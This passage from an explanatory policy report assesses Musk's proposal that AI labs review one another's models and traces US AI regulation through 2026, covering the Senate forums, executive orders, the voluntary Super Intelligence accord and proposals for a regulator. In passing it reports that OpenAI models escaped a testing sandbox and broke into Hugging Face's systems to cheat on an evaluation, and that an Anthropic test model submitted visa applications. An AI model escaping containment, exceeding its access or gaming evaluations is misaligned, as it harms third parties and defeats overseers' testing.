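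He put rivals ahead of officials because he thought they were more competent to judge. He told The Economist that someone in government who "isn't driving the frontier of AI" would find it hard to know whether a model should be released. The argument has some merit, because rival labs have built similar systems and know where the weaknesses tend to be, and several independent sets of tests should catch more than one. The FAA, one of the agencies Musk held up as a model, has had the same trouble with expertise and lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. Critics partly blamed that arrangement after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The lesson is that relying on the industry's experts makes an independent regulator more necessary.

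The reviewers in Musk's plan also have mixed incentives because, unlike sports referees, they compete with the labs they review. Musk thinks competitors will "keep the others honest", since each gains by exposing a rival's mistakes. But each would also gain by exaggerating them. Or labs might go easy on each other, because a lab criticised one month will be reviewing its critic's model the next.

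A review just before release would also miss dangers that arise earlier. In the week The Economist published the interview, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did it to cheat on an internal evaluation. Rivals given a week's access before launch would have started their review after the break-in. Musk's regular calls might have helped other labs avoid the same mistake, but similar cooperation already exists. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities and threats through the Frontier Model Forum. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that they don't share unreleased models, and xAI is not a member.

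The other labs declined Musk's proposal, according to the headline of the German article *Elon Musk schlägt vor, dass sich KI-Firmen gegenseitig kontrollieren* (2026). *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic instead proposed giving independent evaluators continuing access to the labs, with offices and company laptops, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI committed to this. Mark Zuckerberg said each lab should ensure its own safety. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that market forces were enough and that no new laws were needed.

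Trade secrets are one likely reason for the reluctance. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets. A company that hesitates to let an evaluator publish would probably not want a competitor to do so, and Musk's plan depends on competitors being free to go public.

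Some critics thought the industry's plans gave the labs too much power. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's idea that a few labs could agree on standards under a waiver from antitrust law. He wrote that the rules should not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies" (quoted in Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). His objection also applies to Musk's plan, because the biggest companies would be the reviewers and a smaller one might depend on their approval.

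### A change of mind, or the same wish in a new form

Musk's remarks to the G20 technology ministers on 1 September 2026 are the strongest evidence that he changed his mind about government. He said that European Union policy "inhibits progress", according to the Reuters report in Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). *머스크·저커버그, G20에 "AI 규제 풀고 데이터센터 늘려야"* (정, 2026), a Korean report that draws on AFP and Reuters, reports that he favoured allowing new technology in principle and regulating it once problems appear. A video summary that a forum user reposted describes this as "default legal", as opposed to "default illegal" (SmokingJoe, 2026, in *Elon Musk Warns Against AI Regulation, Predicts 1 Billion Humanoid Robots*). The summary is a weak source for his exact words, but it matches the Korean account of what he meant.

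If he meant this to cover frontier AI, it reverses what he told the governors in 2017 and reporters in 2023, which was that government should act before the harm occurs. He had also spent the first months of 2025 leading the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's drive to cut federal staff and spending, which suggests that his faith in regulators was not growing.

The opposite reading is that Musk has always wanted someone outside a company to check its work, and has only changed his view of who could do it soonest. He called regular meetings between labs the "most immediate" step, and *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, reports him saying that peer review need not wait for a new regulator. Both remarks treat outside checks as something to do now, which leaves room for an agency later.

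He had also just backed a more official arrangement. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight that would test frontier models before release. Reviews would start out voluntary and could become binding, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Hassabis modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers, and Musk publicly endorsed the idea, according to Webull's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google*. Such a body would answer his complaint about expertise, since industry money could pay for specialists, and competitors would not have to judge each other. By May 2026 his own company, xAI, had also signed a voluntary agreement to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its models, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*.

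Both readings are partly right. Musk still believes, as he has since at least 2017, that AI companies shouldn't be the only judges of their own models, but he has lost confidence in officials as the first people to judge them. Government's lack of knowledge was already well known in 2023, when he proposed to remedy it by forming a group to gain insight, but in 2026 he treated it as a reason to go around government. The G20 remarks are harder to reconcile with his call two weeks later for tests before release. He may exempt frontier models from his general rule about new technology, or he may want the tests to stay voluntary. When Amodei published his plan for slowing AI down, Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later clarified that he agreed about the danger, not the whole regulatory plan, according to 澎湃新闻. That suggests he was wary of new government powers even when he wanted more safety testing.

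Musk's plan still needs some role for government. If a lab ignores its competitors' warnings, a public body has to be able to stop the release, or a court has to award damages afterwards. Damages are little use against extinction, because no one would survive to claim them. Musk has not said which agency would act or what it could order. He left these questions open in 2023, and they are the ones his plan most needs to answer.

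### The charge of self-interest

Musk owns xAI, which competes with the companies he wants checked. Peer review would give xAI an early look at its rivals' best models, and it has more to learn than the leader does. In July 2026 he conceded that "No company has released a model as good as Mythos/Fable", referring to Anthropic's models (Zimmermann, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*). API access would show competitors what the models could do and give them time to prepare a response, though it wouldn't reveal how Anthropic built its models. Musk had also sued OpenAI and lost, which makes him an awkward judge of its products, though he said he would set personal differences aside "for the good of the world".

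At the All-In Summit, Musk mocked OpenAI and Anthropic for warning of a 10% chance of destroying humanity and then asking investors how many shares they wanted. He had given similar odds himself, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had already sold shares to the public.

The natural reply is that a rule binding every lab would bind Musk's too. This is somewhat persuasive for his earlier positions. He started calling for regulation years before he founded xAI, which still had no product on sale when the forum met. Strict licensing would probably have hurt xAI more than OpenAI, for the reason Krishna gave. SB 1047 would also have applied to xAI once its models crossed the bill's thresholds.

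But the same rules can affect labs unequally. A two-week review shrinks the leading lab's advantage, while a lab that is behind gives up less and learns more. The reply also depends on a binding rule, but the peer review Musk proposed could start without one, and a lab could then withdraw whenever the results became inconvenient.

His company's record with binding rules is mixed. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, arguing that the disclosure would expose trade secrets and force it to speak. In April 2026 it sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems. Neither law is mainly about catastrophic risk, so someone could consistently oppose both and still want a referee for the most dangerous models. xAI made roughly that distinction in Europe in July 2025, when it agreed to sign the safety and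 security chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI but objected to the rest. The lawsuits still weaken the claim that Musk accepts any rule that binds his competitors equally, because the California law applied to them too.

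## What Washington did after the forum

### Eight more forums and a roadmap

Schumer held the other eight AI Insight Forums between 24 October and 6 December 2023. They covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses such as lending and health care, elections, privacy and liability, copyright and transparency, extreme risks, and national security. The forum on extreme risks, whose official title included the words "doomsday scenarios", covered Musk's subject, but he did not attend it.

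On 15 May 2024 Schumer, Rounds, Young and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, published their conclusions in *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a roadmap for Senate committees, not a bill. Its most definite recommendation was to raise spending on civilian AI research to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. The senators took the figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress set up in 2018 and Eric Schmidt chaired. That is very likely why Schmidt mentioned the same sum at the first forum.

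The senators were much vaguer about high-risk systems. They wanted existing consumer protection and civil rights law to apply to AI, and asked committees to look for gaps. They encouraged companies to test their models and hold back any that fell short of industry standards. They also asked committees to work out when the law should require an evaluation before release. That request is the closest the roadmap comes to Musk's referee, but the senators did not say who would evaluate the models, and they proposed no new agency or licensing.

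A coalition of civil society groups, including the AI Now Institute, answered the roadmap with a shadow report. They mainly objected that the industry had got a firm spending target while people already harmed by AI had got suggestions for further study. Schumer defended the roadmap, arguing that AI was changing too quickly for rushed rules and that committees should pass each bill when it was ready instead of waiting for one large law. That fairly describes how Congress works, but the roadmap gave the committees no deadlines. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing the research money or the national privacy law the senators supported. It also had not passed the main bills on AI in elections, though Schumer had thought election rules might have to come first.

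The clearest case of a recommendation that became law is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. It makes publishing intimate images of people without their consent a crime, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them. It does not address civilizational risk. The four senators who wrote the roadmap had asked committees to consider such a law, but the roadmap probably had little to do with the act's passage, because Ted Cruz, who was not one of the four, led the bill.

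In 2025, Congress came closer to removing AI rules than to writing them. That May, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

### From required reports to voluntary access

President Biden moved faster than the Senate, signing an executive order on AI safety on 30 October 2023, less than seven weeks after the first forum. Using the Defense Production Act of 1950, he required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The order gave officials no power to stop a release. A president can cancel a predecessor's order without asking Congress, and Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

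In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge conflicting state AI laws in court and to attach conditions to some federal funding, with exemptions for child safety, data centers and the states' own purchasing. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and California's rules for frontier models took effect weeks later. The law professor Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, notes that since January the largest labs have had to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. California therefore imposes binding duties on labs that the federal government only asks to cooperate.

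By the spring of 2026 the White House was paying more attention to safety. The Commerce Department's testing agreements that May covered Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Musk's xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called them a sharp change from an approach that had put speed first. In June Trump signed an order that invites labs to submit new models to the government before release. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give the government exclusive access for up to 30 days. Officials still can't approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

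On 4 August officials went through the details with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Secrecy makes some sense for tests of hacking ability, because a published test would help developers train models to pass it. But it means outsiders can't tell what a model has to pass, or whether a model already on sale failed.

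### September 2026

The leading labs then asked for more restraint than the government was asking of them. In July, 1,134 lab employees had signed a letter urging the government to build the means to pace AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman and Musk agreed. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

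Any of these companies could have slowed down alone, but it would have fallen behind its rivals, so they wanted to coordinate. Huamani and Chan list competition, profit and Trump's opposition as the main obstacles. Amodei therefore asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could agree on safety measures without being prosecuted for collusion.

Trump responded the next day from his golf resort in Ireland. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, he agreed that "we can put guardrails" but said "negative forces" were bringing up things that won't happen. On 14 September he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

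A week later, at the United Nations, more than 20 countries called for mandatory testing and independent review of the most advanced models. The United States did not sign, and neither did Britain, France, China or Russia.

On 29 September Trump had lunch with more than 30 guests, most of them technology executives, and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for AI. Six company leaders signed with him: Musk, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended, but his company did not sign.

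The document is under 400 words long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and hacking that nobody intended.
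2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", but the accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". He also told reporters that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI, all of that" (Kinnard, 2026, *'We can't stifle it': Trump says AI leaders 'have to self-police'*). Those bodies investigate and prosecute crimes, usually after the damage is done, whereas Musk argued in 2023 for acting before it.

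Musk said that the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework", according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). That phrase describes his own peer review proposal better than it describes the accord, because none of the accord's four layers gives a lab access to a competitor's model. The only outsider is the auditor, whom the company chooses and pays.

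Public companies also pay their own financial auditors, but the law requires the audit, and a public board inspects the audit firms. The accord has neither safeguard. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, asked who would punish a company that broke its word, and said an audit would not stop an incident. But he also thought companies could not simply ignore such codes when calls for regulation were growing louder. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

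Much of the accord repeats promises that Biden obtained in July 2023, two months before the Senate forum. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised then to have insiders and outsiders test their systems before release. The 2026 accord adds the board committee and the signatures of Musk and Trump.

### What has come of the accord

In early October 2026, Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, a task force with no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity,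 and "model control and accountability". Gold (2026) first reported the announcement in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents or a failure to take responsibility. Emil Michael, a vice chair, is building a system for labs to report breaches and hacks early. But the members discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), and it is unclear what they could do to a company that reported late.

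The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. They agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are to follow by 31 January 2027. The White House says only that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The dates make it possible to check whether the companies keep their promises. However, Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore hire an auditor by 31 December and still have no completed audit years later.

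### Three proposals for a regulator

By mid-September 2026, there were three proposals that would have gone further than the accord. Gadinis argues against all three and describes each in a single sentence, so his account is better evidence that they existed than of how they would work.

John Thune, the South Dakota Republican who leads the Senate majority, wanted an office that could block a model's release. That is a stronger power than any Musk asked for at the forum, but like Musk's peer review plan, it would not cover harm done during training or testing.

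The Treasury wanted an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) that would report to a Treasury official. This proposal resembles the plan from Demis Hassabis that Musk endorsed in July. FINRA can fine or expel stockbrokers because federal law makes most of them join and puts FINRA under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Without a similar law, an AI lab could leave a body that ruled against it.

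Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the most drastic plan, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Musk's first guess in 2023 was also "Perhaps a Department of AI", but he imagined a referee that would oversee continued development. In November 2026, the magazine Reason objected that the ban would cover systems already in use (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*). If that reading is right, the bill would be far more burdensome than Musk's referee, and justifying it would require a correspondingly higher estimate of the danger.

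### Could a new agency be independent?

In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission. The law that created the commission lets a president remove its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Trump had alleged none of these. She sued, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court sided with Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*, although it had upheld that protection in 1935. According to Gadinis, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House.

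He concludes that an AI regulator would also answer to the president. Whether Congress created an office, a department or a Treasury-supervised body, a federal official would make the final decisions, and the president could fire that official at will. A president who thinks he is the only guardrail AI needs could dismiss a regulator who blocked a popular model, or pressure one to delay a model from a company he disliked.

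Gadinis would rather have a private board write the standards and independent auditors check the labs against them, as in accounting. International accounting standards began in 1973 with a committee run by the profession. In 2001 its successor board cut its ties to the industry, and the board's members left their firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control.

The argument is right about independence from the president. Musk's "stands on its own" can still describe an agency outside any department, as the FCC is, but after *Slaughter* the president can fire the leaders of such an agency. It is more important, though, that a referee be independent of the companies it regulates. Presidents have long been able to fire the heads of the FAA and the Food and Drug Administration, and both agencies have still kept unsafe products off the market. Congress can also write the tests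 into law, make the agency publish its results and let courts overturn decisions that ignore the evidence.

How well this works depends on what happens when the agency does nothing. Under licensing, a model can't be released until an official approves it, so a president who wanted it released would need an official to sign an approval that a court could review. If the agency only has the power to block, the model is released unless an official objects, and the president could prevent the objection by firing that official. Courts rarely force an agency to act. Thune's office would therefore be more exposed to presidential pressure than a licensing body.

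The accounting model has the same problem. By Gadinis' own account, the profession's committee reformed itself after the SEC refused to recognise its rules. American companies follow their own private board's standards because the SEC requires it, and the president can now fire the SEC's commissioners too. A private board could usefully keep technical judgements away from the White House, but someone in government would still have to enforce them.

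### The position in December 2026

The United States has no stand-alone AI regulator. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models by agreement with the labs, is part of the Commerce Department. The NSA's role under the June order depends on developers volunteering, and Clayton's task force is temporary. None of the three can stop a release. Musk said in 2023 that an agency was "likely at some point" but gave no date, so he could still be right.

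Democrats won both houses in November, so Thune will lose control of the Senate's agenda when the new Congress takes office in January 2027. Casar has called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the new session. The newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses. On the day of the accord, Trump said he would "never stifle" the technology, but he also signed a text that leaves room for future laws. His task force's 120 days run out about six weeks after the new members take office.
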